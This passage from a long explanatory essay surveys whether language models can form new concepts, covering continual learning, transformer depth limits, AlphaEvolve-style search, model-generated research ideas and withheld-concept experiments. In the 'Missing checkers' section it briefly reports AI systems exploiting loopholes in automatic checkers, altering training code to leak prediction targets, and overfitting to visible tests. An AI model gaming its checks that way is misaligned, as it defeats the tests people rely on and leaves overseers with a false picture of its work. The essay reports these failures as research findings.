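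Byrnes makes a similar argument about databases. A man from 30,000 BC who received 1,000 modern textbooks could not start designing a cheaper laser scanner, because he wouldn't know what a laser was. Language models already understand much of what people have written, so they are better placed than this man, but they would be in his position in a field nobody has invented yet. One reader pointed out that AI research may not require learning this deeply on the job, because researchers can still find plenty of easy improvements using the field's existing concepts.

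#### Retraining

Developers do change a model's weights, but usually months apart. They can add a model's successful work to the training data for its successor, so a line of models can learn even though each released version stays fixed. Byrnes mainly claims that imitating people who can keep learning can't give a model the same ability. He does not deny that a program could collect data and retrain a model in a loop, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and get them into their own weights, and he replied "Time will tell!" to a reader who challenged this.

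A model with fixed weights could still form a concept and use it until its input is cleared. To rule that out, Byrnes needs his further claim that a model cannot build a deep enough understanding within its input.

### Continual learning in 2026

A transformer's weights are easy to change, but training on a new task can ruin its performance on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several partial remedies. Developers can mix some of the old data with the new, and one version of this method let a model with 10 billion weights absorb new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from other sources, because the model learns from its own outputs and so stays closer to its previous behaviour.

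Some forgetting is less serious than it looks. Andrew Lampinen explains in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a network can keep information about an old task after its performance drops, and that retraining only the output layers can restore that performance. He also describes the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at later learning. Loss of plasticity would matter more for concept creation, since new concepts have to build on earlier ones.

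Another method uses less compute by leaving the main weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares these additions to sticky notes in a book and says it would take far too many to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces the additional weights for it. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning because he thinks it stores new information without building new understanding.

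Companies also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification. Before and after release, a model accumulates safety reviews, benchmark reports and integration tests, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, the results may no longer hold.

#### How well do current systems learn from experience?

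Most current agents learn on the job by keeping notes or by leaving their earlier work in the input. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent must discard some of what it has learned.

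The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience, and calculated its gain as:

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

An agent that earned 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, would gain 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, gaining 25.4 percent with its whole history left in the input. It gained 18.2 percent when it kept a notepad instead. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

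Agents did worst on the task most like concept creation, which asked them to find patterns across health studies in which misleading factors hid the real causes. Experts had confirmed that the patterns were learnable, but the best system's score stayed near zero, and agents seemed to be misled by chance correlations. The models tested were released by the spring of 2026, and the researchers did not test any method that changes weights.

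*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. For example, an engineer's list of bug fixes at the first level becomes the basis for testing a chip's security at the fourth. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 47.7 percent of levels and finished all five in 23.3 percent of tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level.

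This need not be a failure to learn, because an agent must pass each level to reach the next, and any levels it doesn't reach count as failures. Opus 5 passed 86 percent of first levels, then 66, 69, 85 and 70 percent of the second through fifth levels it reached, so it did not get steadily worse. An agent that passed any level 75 percent of the time would finish about 24 percent of tasks (0.75⁵), even if it forgot nothing. The exam's developers note that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require another run with the agent's memory reset before each task.

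*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tests whether experience becomes automatic, as when someone stops trying an action that has failed several times. None of its 17 models scored above 66 percent overall. They did much better at picking up preferences (75.0 percent) than at learning to hold back (17.6 percent). The paper attributes the low scores to the models' architecture, but a test of finished models can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

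Continual learning is therefore still weak, but nothing in this research shows that transformers can't do it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods based on changing weights may be closer than most people assume, which could bring AGI sooner than expected.

### Network depth

The strongest result about transformers as such is in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), where William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision, which grows only slowly with the length of the input. For an input of a million tokens, the precision is on the order of 20 binary digits.

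TC0 is the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. The circuit is made of simple gates, including ones that check whether most of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of it, such as its square or cube. The circuit's depth, meaning the number of gates a signal passes through from start to finish, can't grow with the input's length, so the circuit can do many operations at once but only a fixed number in a row.

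Adding, multiplying and sorting are all in TC0, but keeping track of five cups while someone swaps them probably isn't, because each swap acts on the arrangement left by the last one. Complexity theorists generally assume that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

If the model can write down the arrangement after each swap, the task becomes easy. It only has to apply one swap at a time, and its written record carries the result forward. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed this effect in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes the main results, which use somewhat idealized versions of attention:

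| Written steps for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | At most what a computer can do in about n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

For a 1,000-token input, log n is about 10, so a few words of reasoning add little. A thousand written steps add a lot, and a million (n²) add more. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that written reasoning lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

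#### From computation to concepts

The TC0 result limits how a model's abilities can grow as inputs get longer, but it is less informative about any one input. A network can combine the cup swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,000 swaps this takes 10 rounds, so a network with dozens of layers might manage it in one pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can handle this kind of tracking.

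A new concept also doesn't have to require deep computation. Multiplying mass, radius and speed is well within TC0, so a single pass could check that the product stays the same for a ball on a string. Thinking of that product among all the quantities one could calculate is harder, but a model can spread that search over thousands of written steps. People have a similar limit. A brain cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a half-second judgement can involve only about a hundred successive steps, but people can form concepts by thinking for longer.

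The results for written reasoning also don't prove that models can create concepts. They show that some setting of the weights would carry out a given computation, but training might never find that setting. Byrnes points out that a language model could use its written text to simulate a computer step by step without understanding what the computer was doing. We can't use the theorems to predict the outcome of his linear algebra experiment, which is about what a trained model would understand.

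### Staying within learned structure

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that language models can only move within structures they built during training. He pictures an enormous table in which each row is a possible prompt and lists a probability for every token that could come next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts of just 20 tokens would need about 10⁹⁴ rows, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, so a model has to compress the table. Misra describes the result as a set of manifolds, which are curved surfaces with few dimensions inside a space with many. On his account, a model reasons well while it stays on these surfaces and produces confident nonsense when it leaves them. A theory such as relativity would require a new manifold, which he thinks current models can't create.

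Misra and colleagues tested part of this account in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025). They trained small transformers on puzzles for which they could calculate exactly how uncertain an ideal reasoner would be. One kind of puzzle uses a hidden one-to-one matching between two sets of items. If each set has 20 items and the model has seen 12 of the pairs, eight partners remain possible for the next item, so the correct uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The transformers came within about a thousandth of a bit of the correct values, while networks of similar size without attention did far worse.

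This is good evidence that transformers can reason precisely about a set of possibilities they learned in training. It provides little evidence about whether they can go beyond that set, because every puzzle had a fixed set of possible answers. The claim about manifolds also needs a clear test of when a model has left a manifold. Trivially, a model with fixed weights can produce only what those weights allow, but this may include ideas that nobody has had.

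In 2020, Misra used examples in a prompt to get GPT-3 to translate questions about cricket statistics into a query language he had invented. GPT-3 could not have seen that language before, but it had seen many similar ones. Whether it stayed on a known manifold depends on how broadly one defines the manifold. Further training can change these manifolds, so Misra's claim is more about a trained model than about the transformer design.

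#### Fractured representations

Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues raise a different worry, that standard training may produce networks that give the right outputs but are badly organized internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers used gradient descent to train the other network, which had the same architecture, to reproduce the finished picture.

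The networks produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently. The researchers plotted what each unit contributed, then varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth and changing another made an eye wink, while the face stayed symmetrical where it should. In the other network, changing weights mostly distorted the whole picture. The researchers call the other network's organization a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that information that belongs together is scattered across the network and information that should be separate is mixed up.

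If large language models have the same problem, it could limit their ability to create concepts. A learner that stores the left and right sides of a face separately may draw the same skull as one that stores "the two sides of a face match" as a single rule, but only the second can apply that rule to any face.

The measurements support this for a few small networks that draw pictures, but applying them to language models is a guess. A network trained to draw one skull gains nothing from storing symmetry in a reusable form. Language models may differ because the same idea appears in many contexts in their training and they have limited space to store it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet had a single internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions in several languages and to photographs. This is some evidence of unified storage, though a famous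 landmark is easier to store well than an abstract idea. Both networks in each of Stanley's pairs had the same architecture, so whatever went wrong came from how the researchers trained them.

### Slow learning

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 12. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

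This difference matters for concept creation because a new idea has few examples at first. A system that needs thousands of examples may do well in established fields but badly at the edge of knowledge. The difference also affects how to interpret the models' successes. Byrnes says that someone who had spent about 100 years reading two billion lines of code, day and night, could finish an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. On this view, the growth in METR's time horizons reflects what models already know more than how well they learn.

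Yann LeCun, although a critic of language models, objects to comparing children and models by words alone. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes of visual data per second, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, has received a similar amount, 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun concludes that AI should learn from video. But blind children also learn language and abstract concepts, so visual data can't explain the whole difference between children and models.

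The comparison also mixes two kinds of learning: training, which needs enormous amounts of data, and in-context learning, which can work from a couple of examples. The open question is how far in-context learning can go, which leads back to Byrnes's textbook.

#### What BabyLM shows

The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, tests how much of the difference comes from poor methods. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organizers reported that the first year's winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The best of the 31 entries in 2024 combined two training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. It chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 percent of the time, but scored under 60 percent on a test of basic knowledge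 about the world, where guessing would give 50.

Good ideas helped, but the 2024 organizers also found that entries that used more computation did better. The 2025 rules limited models to ten passes through the data, which is still more exposure than a child gets, since a child hears most sentences once.

Demski changed his mind partly because of the BabyLM competition. He used to think that transformers could not represent human concepts properly and so had to memorize many cases that people cover with one generalization. If that were right, nobody should have been able to reach GPT-2's level of linguistic competence on so little text, yet BabyLM entrants did, on small budgets. He now thinks a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4 or higher with about as much data as a person gets. He thinks data efficiency has been low mainly because companies had plenty of data and easier ways to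 improve their models.

Benson-Tilsen objects that this relies on results nobody has produced. He says he would be confused, and would shorten his timelines somewhat, if someone matched GPT-4 using only about ten times as much text as a well-read person reads in 50 years. But he considers sample efficiency a side issue, and a model that came up with interesting concepts by itself would change his view much more.

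The winning BabyLM entries were transformers, so the architecture can learn grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But every sentence displays grammar, and the same models scored close to chance on tests of knowledge about the world. The competition doesn't test whether a model can form a concept that its training data don't contain.

### What LeCun and Sutton would build

LeCun wants AI to learn a model of the world by predicting what will happen in it. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture, predicts an abstract description of the future instead of every detail. For a falling glass, it would aim to predict that the glass will break, but not where each piece will land. The system could then plan by predicting the results of different actions. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes recent work by LeCun and colleagues on a world model that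 keeps adapting after training. If an object turns out to be lighter than expected, the model adjusts while it is planning.

Richard Sutton would prefer an agent to learn everything from its own experience. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build such agents, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that regularly replaces little-used units in a network with new ones.

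Sutton's proposed OaK architecture also has an explicit procedure for forming concepts. The agent picks out features of its experience, such as being near a door, and sets itself the problem of bringing each one about. It learns a skill for doing so, learns to predict where the skill will lead, and uses both to plan. It keeps the features that prove useful and builds new ones from them. In theory, this meets the conditions for concept creation better than next-word prediction does, because the agent itself selects and reuses ideas. But nobody has shown it working on anything close to the range of problems that language models handle.

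Neither proposal requires giving up transformers. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a video model built on LeCun's design, is made of transformers, and continual backpropagation changes how a network learns without requiring a particular kind of network. LeCun and Sutton disagree with the language-model companies mostly about what an AI system should learn from and when it should stop learning.

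## Whether combining known ideas is enough

Even a model that never formed a new concept might achieve a lot by combining existing ones. Nobody can read more than a tiny share of the scientific literature, so many useful combinations have probably never occurred to anyone. A language model has read a large part of it and can try combinations continuously. If there is a reliable way to check the results, the system can keep the good ones and combine those in turn. After enough rounds, its ideas might be as far from ours as modern mathematics is from counting. Some of them would presumably be reusable units, which is what we mean by concepts.

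People who take this view add that human concepts also come from earlier ones. A reader of Andy Masley's blog gave the example of negative numbers, which grew out of subtraction, debt and the idea of nothing. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, argues that people can't have ideas completely independent of what they have read or experienced, so "bounded by training data" describes humans as well. He also wrote that models had not yet produced any notable new ideas, but mathematical results from 2026 have made that claim out of date.

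### Deductive and inductive closure

In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski described how far combining known ideas could go partly in terms of the deductive closure of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from what people already know. Suppose one book says that every plant in a certain family is poisonous, and another lists a newly found plant in that family. The closure then includes the fact that the new plant is poisonous, even if nobody has read both books.

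The inductive closure adds general rules that the system infers from the data, including facts it has just deduced. The system then draws conclusions from those rules, looks for patterns in the conclusions, and repeats the process. Demski thought this was realistic partly because a model had already inferred a hidden function from examples.

Here is a small case with four sources:

- A clockmaker's catalogue lists three pendulums, 25, 100 and 225 centimetres long.
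- A repairer's notebook says that the same pendulums take 1, 2 and 3 seconds to swing out and back.
- A traveller's diary says that the hanging lamps in three churches take 4, 5 and 6 seconds.
- A builder's accounts give the heights of those churches' ceilings as 6, 8.25 and 11 metres.

In the first round, the system matches the catalogue to the notebook and infers that the length in centimetres is 25 times the square of the time in seconds. In the second round, it applies this rule to the lamps and calculates that they hang 4, 6.25 and 9 metres below the ceiling. That puts every lamp 2 metres above the floor, so the system infers that the builders chose that height. None of the sources mentions this, and nobody could have seen the pattern in the church records without the rule from the clocks.

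So far the system has used only familiar ideas, but further rounds could lead to something more like a concept. In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer found that his pendulum clock, which kept good time in Paris, lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. The 25 in the rule is slightly smaller in Cayenne. A system might notice that this number varies from place to place, treat it as a quantity in its own right, and use it to predict how fast stones fall. It would then have something close to the concept of the local strength of gravity. Benson-Tilsen doubts that language models can take steps like picking out that number as worth keeping.

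Both closures describe what a system could reach in principle, but give little indication of how long that would take. For example, the deductive closure of the axioms of arithmetic contains every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them. Induction can also go wrong. If each inferred rule builds on the previous ones and has a 90 percent chance of being right when they are right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 35 percent.

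Demski thought that the deductive closure alone would beat all human experts on questions that call for expertise rather than creativity, and that this was arguably dangerous already. He did not think the models of 2025 could reach it. When he asked them to prove new theorems, they usually made a basic logical error, and newer versions just made errors that were harder to spot. Computer-checked proofs have since resolved that complaint in mathematics. He agreed with Benson-Tilsen that a person who knew everything a language model knows could do a lot that the model can't, which suggests that the models of the time used their knowledge poorly. Benson-Tilsen worried that AI might go on mastering one task after another without becoming much more creative.

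Demski put the limit of current methods at "things-we-can-test", and people can test performance far above their own. Whether he is right depends on how well a system can search with a test to guide it.

### Search with an automatic checker

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind. The user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a checker, which is a piece of code that scores any solution. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

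1. It puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, and a Gemini model proposes a changed version.
2. It runs the new program.
3. The checker scores the result.
4. It stores the program and its score in a database.
5. It picks high-scoring programs from the database for the next prompt, so that the model can vary and combine them.

AlphaEvolve outputs a program, along with whatever the program has built. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually had it write programs that searched for a mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

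AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood for more than half a century, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It came from a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

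Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be reused on blocks within blocks of a larger matrix. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five such levels, so the number of multiplications falls by 10 percent, from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million). Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent.

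#### A new object or a new concept?

The 48-multiplication method is new, so AlphaEvolve can't have copied it. It also makes something possible that wasn't possible before. But a human-written checker picked it out, and AlphaEvolve did not then use it on different problems. People have done that. For example, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system where one can divide by 2. By the four conditions for concept creation, the method is more a new object than a new concept.

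AlphaEvolve also found the 48 multiplications indirectly, by rewriting a numerical program that searched for them. It made 15 changes, including to how the program chose its starting values and measured its errors. If there is a new concept here, it is more likely to be in those changes than in the list of multiplications.

In another case, people clearly supplied the more general idea. Georgiev and colleagues were looking for small Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite grid is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all lie in the set. AlphaEvolve built a promising one from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and got a better result than AlphaEvolve's or any known before. They concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding "the right combination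 of standard ideas" when nobody has had time to look for it, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common kind of change was adjusting numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure, such as replacing a 14-sided arrangement of points with two nested 7-sided ones, were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. In 13 of 15 cases, the researchers could take a program from the middle of a run, tune its settings with an ordinary optimizer, and match or beat the run's final score. So the systems sometimes find new structures, but much of what looks like invention is the tuning of numerical settings.

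### Research ideas written by models

Most research ideas can't be checked automatically, so Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used expert judges in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers to propose projects about prompting language models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics and rank them. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether a person or the model had produced each idea. On a ten-point scale, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

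The researchers may not have been at their best. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it around the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When the team split them into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were good or bad 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the first study to carry out. Of these researchers, 24 received an idea from the model and 19 received one from a person. Each spent about 100 hours running experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

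| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on every measure. They also ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the model was better at making ideas sound good than at finding ones that worked. A combination can be unfamiliar because nobody has thought of it, or because experts can see that it won't help.

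#### What newer models have changed

Both studies used a model from 2024. Newer models can carry out many of their own ideas, so a person no longer has to spend 100 hours on each one. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models proposed ways to improve AI training, wrote the code, ran the experiments and used the results to choose what to try next. On one task, the system raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent that the best student in a Stanford graduate class achieved on the same task. On another, it cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

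The winning idea in mathematics was to leave out two standard parts of the training algorithm and then tune the settings carefully. This worked, but it was a simplification of a known method. When the team used the results to train a model to produce better ideas, its average idea improved but its best did not, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to carry out.

Newer models also write more workable proposals. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) found that systems built on a strong model got nearly full marks for validity and feasibility, so their ranking depended mostly on novelty.

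Language models still produce a narrow range of research ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified the earlier work that each of 11,683 published papers seemed to build on, then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of that work. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. The prompt asked the models to look for gaps across the papers, which may have encouraged such ideas, but the result is still fairly direct evidence that models rely on recombination much more than human researchers do.

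*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 percent as well as the papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as people but rarely proposed the same ways of solving them.

A proposal that resembles no human paper isn't necessarily bad, since a brilliant new concept wouldn't resemble one either. But experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing their source rated such proposals lowest. The study included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger models may do better.

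### Too many combinations

Critics can object that a system needs a sense of which combinations are promising, since it cannot try them all. Goedecke compares a model paired with a checker to a random number generator attached to a program that tests for primes. This setup will find new primes, but nobody would credit the generator with inventing them.

The comparison works because primes are common. Among numbers with about 100 digits, roughly one in 230 is prime, so blind guessing soon finds one. But a 48-multiplication method is specified by 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ possibilities, and blind guessing would never succeed. Something in AlphaEvolve narrowed the search enormously, though much of that narrowing came from the numerical optimizer.

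For open-ended research, the objection is stronger. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each topic in 2024, only about 200 were distinct, so it was mostly repeating itself. Zhong and colleagues found that generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap with human papers. In *HindSight* (2026), the ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. Anthropic built a test of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, in which a model chooses the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent at its highest effort setting, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

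The reply is that a system can learn which ideas are promising by trying them. In the 2026 experiments on AI training, a search that used earlier results did much better than picking the best of the same number of independent ideas. Better judgement also reduces the number of tests needed for each success, even when that judgement is far from perfect. This reply is convincing where tests are quick and success is possible but rare, but much less convincing where a single test takes years.

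### Missing checkers

Many questions have no automatic checker. A computer can count the multiplications in an algorithm, but it can't readily score a theory of consciousness or a new way of thinking about inflation.

However, developers can build checkers for more subjects than one might expect. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes uses in genetics, chip design and power grids. In genetics, AlphaEvolve helped cut a type of error in DNA analysis by 30 percent. AI research is also fairly easy to check, because a company can train a small model and measure its performance. That matters for timelines even if no one ever builds checkers for most of the humanities.

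A checker also has to measure the right thing. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in their checkers instead of solving the problem. In the experiments on AI training, models several times changed the code so that a language model could see the words it was supposed to predict. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to rescore programs for competitive coding problems and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30 percent of the problems. People can fix a loophole once they find it, but a system will find more loopholes as it searches harder.

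### Concepts that change the test

A useful concept can also change what counts as a good answer. A mathematician who knows only positive numbers and zero might write an equation checker that, for x + 5 = 2, accepts "no solution" and rejects −3 as meaningless. This checker would give a lower score to a system that invented negative numbers and answered −3.

A broader test could reward the invention of negative numbers. The ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi, who did not use them, sorted equations involving squares into six types and gave separate rules for each. With negative numbers, one formula covers all six. A checker that gave credit for solving every type with the shortest possible set of rules would therefore reward a system for inventing negative numbers. AlphaEvolve already has a mode a little like this, in which a program must solve a problem for every size instead of just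 one. Georgiev and colleagues got more general ideas when they showed AlphaEvolve solutions only for small sizes.

People still have to choose the broader test, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Even a small hint about the goal can matter. On one version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve did much better after mathematicians told it how small a set was possible. For a grid of about 104 million points, and ignoring constant factors, its sets left out around 94,000 points before the hint and around a million after it.

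Better tuning of known methods also has a limit. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a known method for bounding this exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. The best proven upper bound fell to 2.371177, an advance about as large as most others in the past 40 years. The researchers expect similar work to bring further modest gains, but think a much larger one would probably require new mathematical ideas.

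## Experiments that withhold an idea from a model

The most direct way to test whether a language model can form a concept is to keep a known concept out of its training data and see whether the model arrives at it. Researchers can recognize the concept if it appears, but keeping it out of the data is hard.

In the discussion of his 2023 post, Benson-Tilsen suggested withholding angular momentum, the quantity that stays the same when someone pulls in a ball circling on a string. Developers would delete everything about it from the training data but keep the material on momentum and rotation. They would then train a new model, give it some examples and time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum. Correct answers would surprise and impress him.

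A reader replied that a reasoning model would probably pass. The reader expected that a model shown several different problems involving angular momentum would notice that one combination of position and momentum (r × p in modern notation) recurred, and could then answer questions about it. Benson-Tilsen looked into the history and decided that his own example was underspecified and confused. The idea of angular momentum is older than the cross product (the × in r × p), so he could not say whether the deletion should include the cross product, or what to conclude if a model without the cross product missed the idea.

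The same problem arises elsewhere in physics, for example in withholding the conservation of angular momentum. Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times is this principle applied to a single planet. A model trained on Kepler's law would already have much of the idea, but deleting the law would remove one of the founding laws of astronomy from the training data. It is also unclear whether to delete text about gyroscopes, spinning tops and the spin of the electron.

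The reader's version also gives the model a lot of help. Choosing several problems that share a hidden quantity is part of the discovery, and in ordinary research nobody groups the problems beforehand. The model only has to find what they have in common.

Training a large model from scratch to answer one question is expensive, so researchers have mostly tried cheaper tests. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite well-known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This hides the name of the idea, but the model may have read the solution during training and only need to recognize the puzzle.

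### Naming a hidden city or function

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained existing models on examples that implied a fact without stating it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving the distances between five unnamed places and known cities. One statement put "City 50337" 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third picks one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed place, and added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to ones it had memorized.

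The researchers then asked the models to identify City 50337, which was Paris, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time.

The hidden-function experiment that Demski cited used 19 simple functions with random six-letter names. The models could write code for most of the simplest ones. They could also work out a function's input from its output, which they had not been trained to do. They did worse on functions that both multiplied and added.

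The most encouraging part of the result for believers is a comparison with in-context learning. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the researchers put up to 200 examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. Through training, the model learned a pattern that it mostly missed when its weights were fixed, although the researchers did not let it reason in writing.

Other details support Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's objection that the model had only attached a label to a concept it already had. GPT-3.5 had been trained on a great deal of text about Paris before the experiment labelled it City 50337. *Connecting the Dots* itself suggests that the models inverted functions by applying what they had learned about inverses in pre-training.

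One experiment used examples from two functions out of a set of five, such as x − 1 and 3x, without naming the functions or indicating that there were two. The models later picked the right pair from a list more often than chance, but still did poorly. Even in this experiment, subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3 were familiar ideas.

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models on a hidden rule from physics. They showed o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 successive positions of a planet, with an unexplained number beside ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers. The number was the strength of the Sun's pull, which is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. In their sample prompt, the planet moves from about 27.0 to 25.6 units from the Sun, so the number should rise by about 11 percent.

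Most of the predictions were poor. The training data of all three models certainly included Newton's law of gravitation, so they failed to recognize a familiar concept in an unfamiliar setting, much as Demski's model did with category theory. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

### Learning orbits without learning gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. The training data included no text about physics. The model learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

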